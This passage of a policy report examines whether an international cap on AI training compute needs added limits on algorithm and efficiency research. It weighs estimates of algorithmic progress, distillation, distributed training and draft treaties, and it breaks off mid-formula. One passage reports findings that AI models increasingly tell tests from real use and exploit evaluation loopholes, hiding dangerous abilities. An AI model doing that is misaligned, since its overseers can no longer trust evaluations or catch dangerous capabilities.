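# Restricting AI Algorithm and Efficiency Research Under an International Compute Limit

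## Compute caps and the question of research limits

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation may be used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or on how much computing hardware anyone may hold or use without official monitoring. People who want governments to slow or halt the development of the most powerful AI have been drafting international caps since 2023. They reason that limiting computation should also limit capability, because the most capable systems take enormous amounts of computation to train. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less computation, which lets developers get more out of whatever the cap allows. Some proposals would therefore restrict this research too. Whether a cap needs that restriction is in dispute, partly because it would restrict scientists whose work is thinking, writing and running experiments,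 and partly because it might not work.

### What a cap counts

The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with decimals. The total FLOP of a training run measures how much calculation went into it, much as kilowatt-hours measure electricity. FLOPS, with a capital S, means operations per second and measures hardware speed. Drafters use both units. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), a plan for a worldwide "pause button" on large training runs, gives $10^{25}$ FLOP as an example of a ceiling for a run and $10^{20}$ FLOPS as an example of one for the capacity of a cluster, a group of chips wired to work together.

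For example, a cluster of 10,000 chips, each able to perform $10^{15}$ operations a second, performs $4 \times 10^{18}$ operations a second if it runs at 40% of its maximum speed. It reaches $10^{25}$ FLOP after about 29 days. A regulator who knows the number of chips and the planned length of the run can work out its total compute before it starts.

Training is the process of making a model. A developer runs a very large body of text, images or other data through it and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions improve. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Policymakers could once separate the two easily because almost all the effort to make a model capable went into one big initial run, but this is less true now. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment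 with an advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers use after initial training, such as refining a model for particular tasks or letting it use more computing power on intermediate steps before it answers. More computing power in the initial run still helps. A cap on training alone therefore leaves some room for capability to grow at the inference stage, even if nobody trains a larger model.

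A model's capability depends on compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the processing power that developers devote to the model. Data matters in both quantity and quality. Algorithms include the model's design, the procedure for adjusting its parameters, and many smaller techniques that make training faster or more stable. Compute has had most of the attention, and for good reason. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the computing power behind top models grew by a factor of 1.5 billion in fourteen years. Data and algorithms also improved over that period.

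Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, through better algorithms or better data. The usual way to express the worth of a single improvement is its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one:

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{\text{FLOP needed with the old method}}{\text{FLOP needed with the new method}}$$

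Suppose that training a model to a certain level of programming skill takes $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and someone finds a method with a gain of 3, meaning that it reaches the same skill with a third of the compute, $10^{25}$ FLOP. Under a cap of $10^{25}$ FLOP, developers could not legally train a model with that skill before the discovery but can afterwards, without buying any more chips. Gains from separate improvements multiply if the improvements do not interfere with one another, so gains of 3 and 2 combine to give a gain of 6. For some methods, called scale-dependent improvements, the gain changes with the size of the training run, usually growing as the run gets larger, so a single figure for the gain can be misleading.

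### Why compute and not capability

Governments could test each AI model and forbid those that can do dangerous things. Al Ramiah and colleagues reject this as the main trigger for a pause, because a test for dangerous capabilities can only find the dangers its designers thought of. They also want governments to be able to step in before a dangerous capability exists, but testing requires a model that has already been built. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed.

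Compute is a cruder measure, but it depends on physical chips, which are countable and expensive. A small number of firms design the leading AI chips, and even fewer can manufacture them. Al Ramiah and colleagues identify chip fabrication, distribution and user access as chokepoints where governments could keep a registry of chips, check buyers' identities or build a FLOP limit into the hardware. They concede that not all of these mechanisms are ready, the hardware modifications least of all. By contrast, an engineer can email a training method to someone or take it to a new job from memory.

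FLOP thresholds already exist in law, for example in the European Union's AI Act. Crossing one gives the developer extra duties, whereas exceeding a strict cap would make the training run illegal.

Compute is an imperfect stand-in for capability because the relation between the two changes over time. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that better architectures and training techniques would soon make any fixed threshold out of date, and they want an expert panel to revise it regularly. In late 2026 the same worry led some people in the industry back towards measuring capability. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and use it to inform shared safety standards. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on laboratories to agree on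 limits to how capable their systems become, with safeguards in place before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) collected reactions in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, including one from a staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The staff member doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone, because a very large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

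A limit on perplexity would have the advantage of accounting for better algorithms automatically, because it measures the result, however the developer achieved it. But it would do little to catch a developer who trains a model in secret, because inspectors can score only a model that they find or are given. To find a secret training run, they would still have to look for chips.

### Whether the cap still holds

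A fixed compute cap limits AI capability less with each improvement in algorithms, even if nobody exceeds the permitted FLOP. The authority in charge could respond by lowering the cap, and for a while this would work. After a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, a cap at a third of the old level would keep capability where it was.

A compute cap becomes harder to enforce after several such gains. With the chips in the earlier example, a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP takes about 2,900 chips for 100 days. After five successive gains of 3, which multiply to 243, the same capability takes about 12 chips for 100 days. Twelve chips would fit in a cupboard, so they are much easier to conceal than a data centre with thousands. A rule strict enough to cover them would also catch many people with no interest in building dangerous AI. The five gains are only an illustration. How soon a cap would run into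 this problem depends on how fast algorithms improve and on whether the cap itself slows the research, since researchers need compute to test their ideas.

If lowering the cap cannot keep up with algorithmic improvements, the alternative is to slow those improvements. "Restricting research" can mean at least four things, and people easily confuse them. A government could forbid the research or allow it only under monitoring. It could allow the research but forbid publication of the results. It could withdraw public funding but leave the research legal. Or it could restrict the use of AI systems as researchers, regardless of what it allows humans to do.

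Rules on funding, on publication and on the research itself would affect different groups. Universities depend on grants and open publication, so a funding or publication rule would change their work a great deal. Neither rule would have much effect on a company that pays for its research out of revenue and keeps its best methods secret. The company could keep improving its own training runs within the cap. Only a rule restricting the research itself would constrain it, and enforcing that rule would require someone to know what its engineers are working on, which is far more intrusive than checking what appears in journals.

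Research by AI systems is no longer the side issue it was when the first compute caps appeared. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) puts the growing ability of AI to build the next generation of AI first among the reasons for slowing down. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading laboratories, says the field has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because of this ability. If that is right, a law that restrained only human researchers would miss a large and growing share of the work. Unlike human researchers, AI researchers run on chips, so an authority that already monitors large clusters would at least know where to look for them.

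### From the first draft treaty to late 2026

Proposals for a treaty built around a compute cap date back at least to 2023, when Andrea Miotti, an advocate of strict AI regulation, drafted one with a co-author. Under their draft, states would prohibit all AI systems, civilian and military, above $10^{24}$ FLOP, the "Moratorium Threshold". Between $10^{21}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, they would require safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits. The 10,000-chip cluster would pass the Moratorium Threshold in just under three days.

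The draft's opening article defines "algorithmic improvement" as an advance that either reduces the compute, data, time or cost of developing advanced AI or makes AI more capable. No later article uses the term or restricts such improvement. Instead, the draft acknowledges that dangerous systems will take less compute as algorithms progress, and it provides for a conference at least once a year to review the upper threshold. It also prohibits human-level AI however little compute it takes, so an efficient small training run that produced such a system would be illegal. But the draft's inspections are for large concentrations of hardware, and they would not cover a run that didn't need one.

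Some 2025 proposals tried to close this gap. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, that has warned about advanced AI for two decades, published a draft international agreement that combines limits on training compute with restrictions on research that could get around those limits. Other proposals that year focused on hardware. Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of their mechanisms from earlier work by MIRI researchers, but they would respond to algorithmic progress by revising the threshold, and all the mechanisms they list apply to chips and the people who make, sell or use them.

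Until 2026, mainly specialists discussed these questions. In July of that year, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Within nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). None of them wants to go first, though. Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would slow down only with some assurance that the others won't take advantage. A slower pace is also different from a cap. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, but proposes legal speed limits to prevent full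 recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Governments have not gone as far. The presidents of the United States and China ended their September summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026). The two countries did set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). A few days later, six company heads signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and without new regulatory requirements. As of early December 2026, no international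 agreement in force caps training compute or restricts AI research.

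## How better algorithms wear down a fixed cap

A fixed cap keeps a dangerous AI system out of reach only while training that system takes more compute than anyone can use legally or hide from inspectors. How long this lasts depends on how large the gap between those amounts is today and how fast algorithmic progress closes it. Researchers know neither figure well. The evidence is compatible with rates of progress from about 10% a year to a factor of 60 a year. At the slow end, a cap could hold for decades, and at the fast end, for little more than a year.

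### The arithmetic of erosion

Suppose that a dangerous system takes $C^*$ FLOP to train today, that a developer working under the cap can use $C$ FLOP, and that the requirement falls by a factor of $g$ every year. After $t$ years the requirement has fallen to $C^*/g^t$. The cap fails when that figure reaches $C$:

$$\frac{C^*}{g^t} = C \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t = \frac{\ln(C^*/C)}{\ln g}$$

If a dangerous system takes nine times the compute the cap allows, and better algorithms cut that requirement to a third each year, then after two years the cap will no longer prevent anyone from building it.

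A cap can fail if a permitted training run, or an illegal one on an unmonitored cluster, becomes large enough to produce a dangerous system. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft agreement from MIRI, would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, which are Nvidia data-centre chips, or the equivalent outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

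An H100 can perform roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second. Sixteen of them running at 40% of that speed would perform about $2 \times 10^{23}$ in a year. They would pass $10^{22}$ FLOP in about 18 days, so their owner could easily break the approval rule. Reaching $10^{24}$ would take about five years.

For the dangerous system, take $10^{26}$ FLOP. This is an illustration only, since nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, as Scher and colleagues admit. It is about the size of the largest training runs up to 2025, which, according to Bengio and colleagues, had probably just passed that mark. The cap then lasts as follows:

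| Yearly fall in the compute needed ($g$) | A legal run of $10^{24}$ FLOP is enough after | A 16-chip cluster running for a year is enough after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 11 years | 15 years |
| 3× | 4.2 years | 5.7 years |
| 10× | 2 years | 2.7 years |
| 60× | 1.1 years | 1.5 years |

The 16-chip cluster would still have to run for a year after that. Its owner would gain little by starting earlier and running for longer. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, waiting a year triples what the same chips can achieve, while a second year of computing only doubles it.

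Because the formula uses the logarithm of the gap, even a large error in $C^*$ has a limited effect on how long the cap lasts. If the dangerous system takes $10^{27}$ FLOP, the cap lasts another 2.1 years at a threefold rate and one more year at a tenfold rate. An error in $g$ matters more, because raising it from 3 to 10 cuts the life of the cap by more than half, whatever the size of the gap. A single chip becomes sufficient 2.5 years after the 16-chip cluster does at the threefold rate, or 1.2 years after at the tenfold rate.

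The formula assumes that $g$ stays constant, that new methods reach a secret project as fast as they reach anyone else, and that they help small runs as much as large ones. The last assumption is doubtful, since MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the past decade's gains to scale-dependent improvements. The table would be a forecast only if all three assumptions held, so it is better used to see what follows from each estimate of $g$.

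### The historical estimate and the case against it

Most discussions start from a figure of about 3× a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected published results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and tested 25 models themselves. For 231 models, they had the date, the number of parameters $N$, the amount of training data $D$, and how well the model predicted text from Wikipedia or an older collection of news text.

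They then fitted an equation in which a model's prediction error $L$ falls as the model and its dataset grow. To capture progress, they let each parameter and each piece of data count for more as the years pass:

$$L = \frac{A}{\left(N e^{\alpha'(Y-Y_0)}\right)^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\left(D e^{\beta'(Y-Y_0)}\right)^{\beta}}$$

$Y$ is the year the model appeared and $Y_0$ is a reference year. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how much a larger model or dataset helps, while $\alpha'$ and $\beta'$ describe how fast algorithms improve the use of each. Training compute is roughly $6ND$, so adding $\alpha'$ and $\beta'$ gives the yearly rate at which the compute requirement falls. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation and kept the one that best predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. In that version, the compute needed for a given level of performance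 halves every 8.4 months, or falls by a factor of 2.7 a year.

The estimate is very uncertain. The first version of the paper gave a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months for the halving time, an efficiency gain of about 2× to 6× a year. The conference version by Ho and colleagues gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, or 1.5× to 64× a year. The estimate also covers only pre-training, the large initial run, and omits the later stages that have brought much of the recent improvement.

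A more basic objection is that the equation assumes all developers have equally good algorithms in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this assumption is false and can bias the result. Developers choose how much data and compute to use after they have seen how good their algorithms are. A company with excellent algorithms may not collect a huge dataset, because it can win without one. The equation then underestimates how useful large datasets are and attributes some of the improvement from more data to the passage of time.

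Whitfill has some evidence that this happened. In the equation, the rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by $\beta$, the benefit of extra data. Ho and colleagues estimated $\beta$ at about 0.04, but experiments that hold the algorithm fixed and vary only the data give about 0.37. If the experiments are right, the lower estimate of $\beta$ makes the rate of progress look about nine times too high.

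A rate nine times lower means dividing the exponential rate by nine, not the threefold gain itself. The halving time then grows from 8.4 months to more than six years, and $g$ falls to about 1.1. At that rate, the 16-chip cluster would take more than 50 years to become dangerous, and a compute cap would hardly need research restrictions.

Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, though, and the two values of $\beta$ could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the sizes of the models in their data. The bias could even go the other way, because companies with the best data engineering may have both the best algorithms and the largest datasets. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of 45% a year. The method estimated 93% when better algorithms went with smaller datasets, and 16.5% when they went with larger ones. So the historical figure could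 be badly wrong, but the objection does not establish that progress is slow.

A comparison that doesn't use the equation makes a figure as low as 1.1× a year hard to believe. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, from 2020, and does far better on a broad test of academic knowledge. Epoch AI calculates in its 2026 review, *The least understood driver of AI progress* by Anson Ho, that this implies a gain of 2× to 5× a year. At 1.1× a year, the total gain over five years would be only about 1.6×. A single pair of models is weak evidence, though, and the newer one may have learned partly from material that larger models produced.

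### Catching up is faster than leading

Newer estimates are mostly higher, but they do not all measure the same thing. The catch-up rate is how fast the compute needed for a capability falls after someone first reaches it. The frontier rate is how fast better algorithms would improve the best models if compute stayed the same. Catching up should be faster because followers know the goal is achievable, can often read how the leader reached it, and can use the leader's model to help train their own.

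The highest widely cited estimate is for catch-up progress, meaning how fast the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. It comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, who also co-wrote the draft agreement. Scher grouped models released from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index that averages several benchmarks. For each score level, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any model before them. The median rate of decline was 16× a year, and an average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted most was about 60×. He expected 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

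The method is easy to understand, and it includes later training stages that the historical estimate missed. But many of the lines rest on a handful of models, and some give absurd results. Epoch AI points to one level at which the requirement supposedly fell 30,000× a year. In another case, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month after Grok 4 came out, using about a fifth of the compute. If the requirement kept falling fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of $5^{12}$, or 244 million, in a year. The gap probably arose because xAI used a great deal of compute on Grok 4 to make up for less efficient methods, not because algorithms improved that fast. Developers also train towards popular benchmarks, which makes newer models look better than they are.

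An estimate nearer the frontier comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Individual benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so they combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then treated a model's capability as the sum of a part due to compute and a part due to everything else:

$$\text{capability} = k \ln(\text{training FLOP}) + b$$

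$k$ is the benefit of more compute, and $b$ is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of $k$ comes from comparing models of different sizes within the same family, since one developer had built them all in the same way. Among the most capable models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year and $k$ averaged 0.168. Dividing the yearly rise in $b$ by $k$ and taking the exponential gives a compute saving of about 6× a year. Among the models with the best algorithms, rather than the highest capability, the saving was 9× a year.

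The weak point is $k$, which comes from just 12 models in three of Meta's Llama families. The Llama 2 family implies 4× a year and the Llama 3.1 family implies 20×, and the researchers could not explain the difference. Their full range for the most capable models is 1× to 50×.

Ho's review for Epoch AI weighs these studies together and estimates gains of about 10× a year across all stages of training, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Ho says this guess might change from one day to the next. He is also the first author of both the historical study and the benchmark study, so his review is not an independent check on them, though he judges his own work harshly and calls Whitfill's objection to it potentially devastating. Across his interval, the 16-chip cluster becomes sufficient after 1.6 to 9 years.

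Two 2026 studies give reasons to favour the lower part of that range. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates to arrive at about 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. It relies mainly on the falling price of running models that can answer graduate-level science questions, adjusted for cheaper hardware. Because this measures the compute needed to use a model, it is only indirect evidence about a cap on training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin et al., 2026) estimates the score a developer could expect from a given amount of pre-training compute. It fits curves to early models and checks them against later ones, using about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. The early curves still worked on four of six tasks, with an error below 2%, but the attainable score in mathematical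 reasoning kept rising.

If a fixed budget yields about the same score year after year on four of six tasks, a general tenfold yearly gain looks doubtful. But some of the apparent stability could come from the tests, because scores near the maximum cannot rise much.

The right figure for the formula depends on when the cap takes effect. If it starts before anyone has trained a dangerous system, a secret project has nobody to catch up with and must reach a new capability with far less compute than the leading companies ever used. The frontier rate then applies, and something between 2× and 10× a year is easier to defend than 60×. If a dangerous system already exists when the cap starts, the catch-up rate applies from the first day, and 10× or more is plausible. Scher and colleagues therefore have good reason to insist that a halt come before such a system exists.

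All of these rates are based on data from 2025 or earlier, except for Zhang and colleagues' curves. If Amodei is right that AI systems have drastically sped up AI development since the summer of 2026, the current rate is higher than any of these.

### How much comes from data and distillation

If algorithmic efficiency improved by a factor of 10 a year, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, would use its compute about a million times more efficiently than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. As Epoch AI observes, the two designs are too similar for this to be believable. Both are versions of the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models.

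Better data could explain much of the difference. Early language models learned from barely filtered web pages, whereas developers now select, clean and rewrite their training material and spend billions of dollars a year on it. They also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from with about 3% of the compute, a compute-equivalent gain of more than 30.

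The gain from distillation is partly an accounting effect, because researchers usually count only the compute for the small model and ignore what it took to train the large one. Distillation reduces the compute needed for an existing capability, but it does not by itself take a developer beyond what the larger model could do. A cap that stops the training of more capable models therefore also leaves developers without better models to distill from. Distillation from existing models would continue, spreading today's capabilities to smaller clusters without necessarily producing new capabilities.

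The most sceptical account is *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay by a writer who claims no expertise in training language models. It puts the total gain from better core learning algorithms since 2018, excluding the transformer itself, at less than 10×, which would be about 30% a year. It attributes the rest of the progress to better data, distillation and engineering that fits the software more closely to the chips. The gains from such engineering are limited, because software can't use more than 100% of a chip's capacity.

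As a check, the essay considers nanochat, a small open-source project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. The essay suggests that this could break down into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from engineering and 8× from better data. These factors multiply to 600, but each is a guess. Without the hardware gain, the remaining factor of 100 over seven years is about 1.9× a year, well below Epoch AI's best guess. The comparison involves a very small model, and the rate may be different for large ones.

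Data and distillation probably don't fully explain the efficiency gains. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded the distilled models they could identify and still arrived at 6× a year. Whether a saving comes from a better algorithm or a cleaner dataset makes no difference to a compute cap, but it matters a great deal for a research restriction. A law that stopped work on network designs and training procedures but ignored data would leave what may be the larger source of progress unrestricted.

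### Jumps, new paradigms and distributed training

Scher and colleagues give three reasons why continued research would undermine their agreement. One is the steady improvement described so far. If algorithms keep improving at the historical rate of 3× a year, they expect ordinary consumer computers to become dangerous eventually, and they doubt that monitoring them would be feasible or right.

They also fear sudden jumps. They cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the transformer alone cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of progress at the historical rate. Steady progress gives the authorities time to react, for instance by lowering the cap each year. A jump might give them no warning, and a secret project might be the first to find it. The historical rate covers the years in which the transformer appeared, so it already includes that jump, and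 adding it again would count it twice. But jumps make it harder to predict when a cap will fail. If a new method cut the requirement by a factor of 7.2 tomorrow, the 16-chip cluster would become sufficient after 3.9 years instead of 5.7 at the threefold rate.

The remaining worry is that researchers could find a way to build AI without deep learning, the training of large neural networks that underlies all the leading systems. Scher and colleagues think such a method would probably take far less compute, and they say their agreement would fail if it succeeded. Past trends are no guide here because they all describe progress within deep learning. It is hard to say how much weight this worry deserves. Nobody has shown that an alternative needing far less compute exists, and a cap that failed only once someone found one would still have been useful until then.

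Some changes fall between ordinary progress and a new paradigm. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives the example of reasoning models, which gain capability during inference, which a cap on training does not cover. But if dangerous results required a very large amount of inference, they might still be possible only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching.

Distributed training threatens a cap in a different way. Most large training runs use chips in one place, or in a few places with very fast connections, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Researchers are developing methods that need much less communication, so that clusters far apart can train one model together over ordinary networks. In the formula, this raises $C$ but does not change $C^*$, the compute that a dangerous system takes.

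Fifty linked clusters of 16 chips would cost about $25 million at 2025 prices and could perform $10^{25}$ FLOP in a year, if slow connections did not reduce their output. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, these clusters would be sufficient for the illustrative dangerous system after 2.1 years, compared with 5.7 years for a single cluster. Five hundred such clusters, for about $250 million, would be sufficient without any algorithmic progress. Real networks would waste some of this capacity, and 500 sites are harder to hide than one. But a limit on cluster size would not prohibit them, because each site would be within the permitted size.

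Barnett lists several possible responses. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, which would help because each site generally has to hold a copy of the model. They could lower the permitted number of chips, but this would require more intrusive searches. They could also ask internet providers to look for unusual patterns of data traffic, though Barnett concedes that a skilled group might disguise its traffic, or they could leave the problem to intelligence agencies. Large companies and small groups continue to publish better methods for distributed training, so MIRI's researchers want a research restriction to cover this work as well as work on capability.

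### Can governments reverse the loss?

Barnett, who works at MIRI and helped write its draft agreement, thinks governments mostly could not undo these developments later. If that is right, waiting to see how fast a cap erodes would be risky. *The Closing Window* lists 15 ways governments might lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how reversible each is. Barnett rates five as almost impossible to reverse: continued algorithmic progress, new paradigms, and three that concern the creation or release of dangerous models. Distributed training gets the milder rating of "difficult".

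The rating is surely right for a method that has already spread, because no inspector can confirm that everyone has deleted it. It is less clear why distributed training should be easier to reverse, since it also consists of published methods. The milder rating makes sense only if it refers to the countermeasures, such as memory limits, which can reduce the danger even though people still know the methods.

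Governments cannot make anyone forget an algorithm, but they can still enforce a cap if a dangerous system requires enough chips for them to find. A threefold efficiency gain matters little if the system still needs thousands of chips afterwards, but it matters a great deal if the requirement drops from 40 chips to 13. Barnett acknowledges that there is no clear point of no return and that we may recognise one only after passing it. This is a reason for caution, but it also means that nobody can say how much of the ability to enforce a cap has already been lost.

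Some of the gains may also be less permanent than a published formula. If much of the progress comes from expensive private datasets and access to powerful models, a secret project could not reproduce it just by reading papers. This protection is limited, because datasets and models are files that can be copied. Barnett notes that the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an inexpensive disk.

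Barnett also argues that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. That depends on how far below the danger level they set the cap. If the cap is a third of the compute a dangerous system needs, and that requirement falls tenfold a year, the cap fails in just under six months. With the hundredfold margin in the earlier example, it lasts two years at that rate and over four at the historical rate. Barnett supports the need for restrictions with estimates of 3× to 60× a year, but the 60× figure is Scher's estimate for catching up with existing models, so it would apply to a government that acted after a dangerous system had appeared. A government that acted earlier and set a low cap would have years before it needed to restrict research, unless a sudden jump or a new paradigm came first.

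## Whether a compute cap slows algorithmic research by itself

Estimates of how long a cap would last usually assume that algorithms keep improving at their past rate. But they improved at that rate while developers' compute was growing rapidly each year, and a cap would end that growth. If better algorithms depend on growing compute, the cap would slow algorithmic progress too, and a separate restriction on research would matter less.

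The evidence suggests that a compute cap by itself would partly slow algorithmic research. Researchers needed little compute to find most of the improvements used in recent models, so a cap would not stop them from finding more. But much of the benefit of past improvements appeared only because training runs grew, and a cap would stop that growth.

### What it costs to find a better algorithm

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), published a year before *The Closing Window*, estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop the methods behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Both developers had described their training in unusual detail. From these descriptions, and those of three earlier models in the same families, Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations. For each one, Barnett added up the FLOP of every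 model trained for the paper that introduced it and noted the speed of the hardware.

Many of the totals are tiny by current standards. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. Eight H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed would finish them in three and a half hours. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. They carry out the same mathematics more efficiently, so checking the result doesn't require training a whole model. Some of these still need many chips at once. ZeRO, a way of dividing the memory needed for training among many chips, was tested on hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

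Barnett then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under various caps. A cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100s. MIRI's draft agreement would let anyone keep twice that many chips without monitoring, so unmonitored researchers could have developed at least about half of these innovations.

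Newer innovations tend to take more compute. Excluding those that took negligible FLOP, the compute used per innovation grew by 2.53× a year, with a 95% interval of 1.86× to 3.38×. Falling prices explain only part of this growth, since the computing speed that a dollar buys rose by about 1.3× a year. If the trend continues until 2028, the median innovation of this kind will take $10^{24}$ FLOP, and the median hardware will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks that caps at those levels might slow research, even though they are 10 to 100 times below what developers used for the largest models of 2025. But the trend describes the compute that researchers used, which may be more than they needed, since people with bigger clusters tend to run bigger experiments.

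The catalogue also misses most failed experiments, which papers rarely report and which can use a lot of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. Barnett's totals often leave out later tests of whether a method still works in large models. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale. The catalogue also has no post-training methods and nothing that companies kept secret.

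Because of these omissions, Barnett's figures are lower than the amount of compute the research actually used. But researchers may not have needed all of it, since people with less compute might have used it more carefully. The catalogue also gives every innovation the same weight, whether it is the transformer or a small change to how a network rescales its numbers. Losing half the innovations could therefore mean losing much more or much less than half the progress.

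### Improvements that pay off in large runs

A cap's effect on progress also depends on how much each innovation improves efficiency. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, an MIT FutureTech study by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), estimates these gains. Its first version put the total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 at 6,930×, and the latest revision puts it at 3,360×. The numbers below come from the revision.

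Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the historical estimate by Ho and colleagues, which implies a gain of about 22,000× over the same years. They first ran ablations, in which researchers remove one improvement from a modern model and measure how much more compute it then needs. Most improvements were worth less than 1.5×. At about $10^{15}$ FLOP, a very small run, everything they tested made a modern transformer only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that dominated language modelling before it. Published estimates for better datasets, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and networks that activate only some of their parts at a time raised the total to about 76×, leaving a factor of nearly 300× unexplained.

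Most of the gap closed when they looked at larger runs. They trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size and found that the prediction error $L$ of each design falls with training compute $C$ along a curve of the form

$$L = 1.9 + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

The 1.9 is the part of the error that no model can remove. The exponent $\alpha$ is 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer, so the transformer gains more from each increase in compute. Setting the two errors equal shows how its compute-equivalent gain grows with the size of the run:

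$$\text{gain} \propto C^{\,0.093/0.067 - 1} \approx C^{\,0.39}$$

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. At $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, the study's figure for the 2023 compute frontier, switching from LSTMs to early transformers gave a 352× advantage.

The other large scale-dependent improvement was a better way of dividing compute between a larger model and more data. Under Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model about five times larger and use about twice as much data. Under the later "Chinchilla" rule, the developer would increase both roughly threefold. The efficiency gain from this change was 3.7× at the 2023 scale, and it keeps growing in larger runs.

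The two changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, and the improvements that work equally well at any scale combine to only 2.6×. In runs of $10^{16}$ FLOP, algorithms may have improved by only about 20×, less than the 32× that hardware would gain in a decade under Moore's law.

Much of what looks like a steady flow of inventions may therefore be the growing return on a few old ones. A transformer's advantage over an LSTM increases whenever someone trains a bigger transformer, even if nobody has a new idea. A cap would stop this kind of progress. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability depends on algorithmic quality $A$ and training compute $T$ like this:

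$$\text{capability} = \min(A, T) \times T$$

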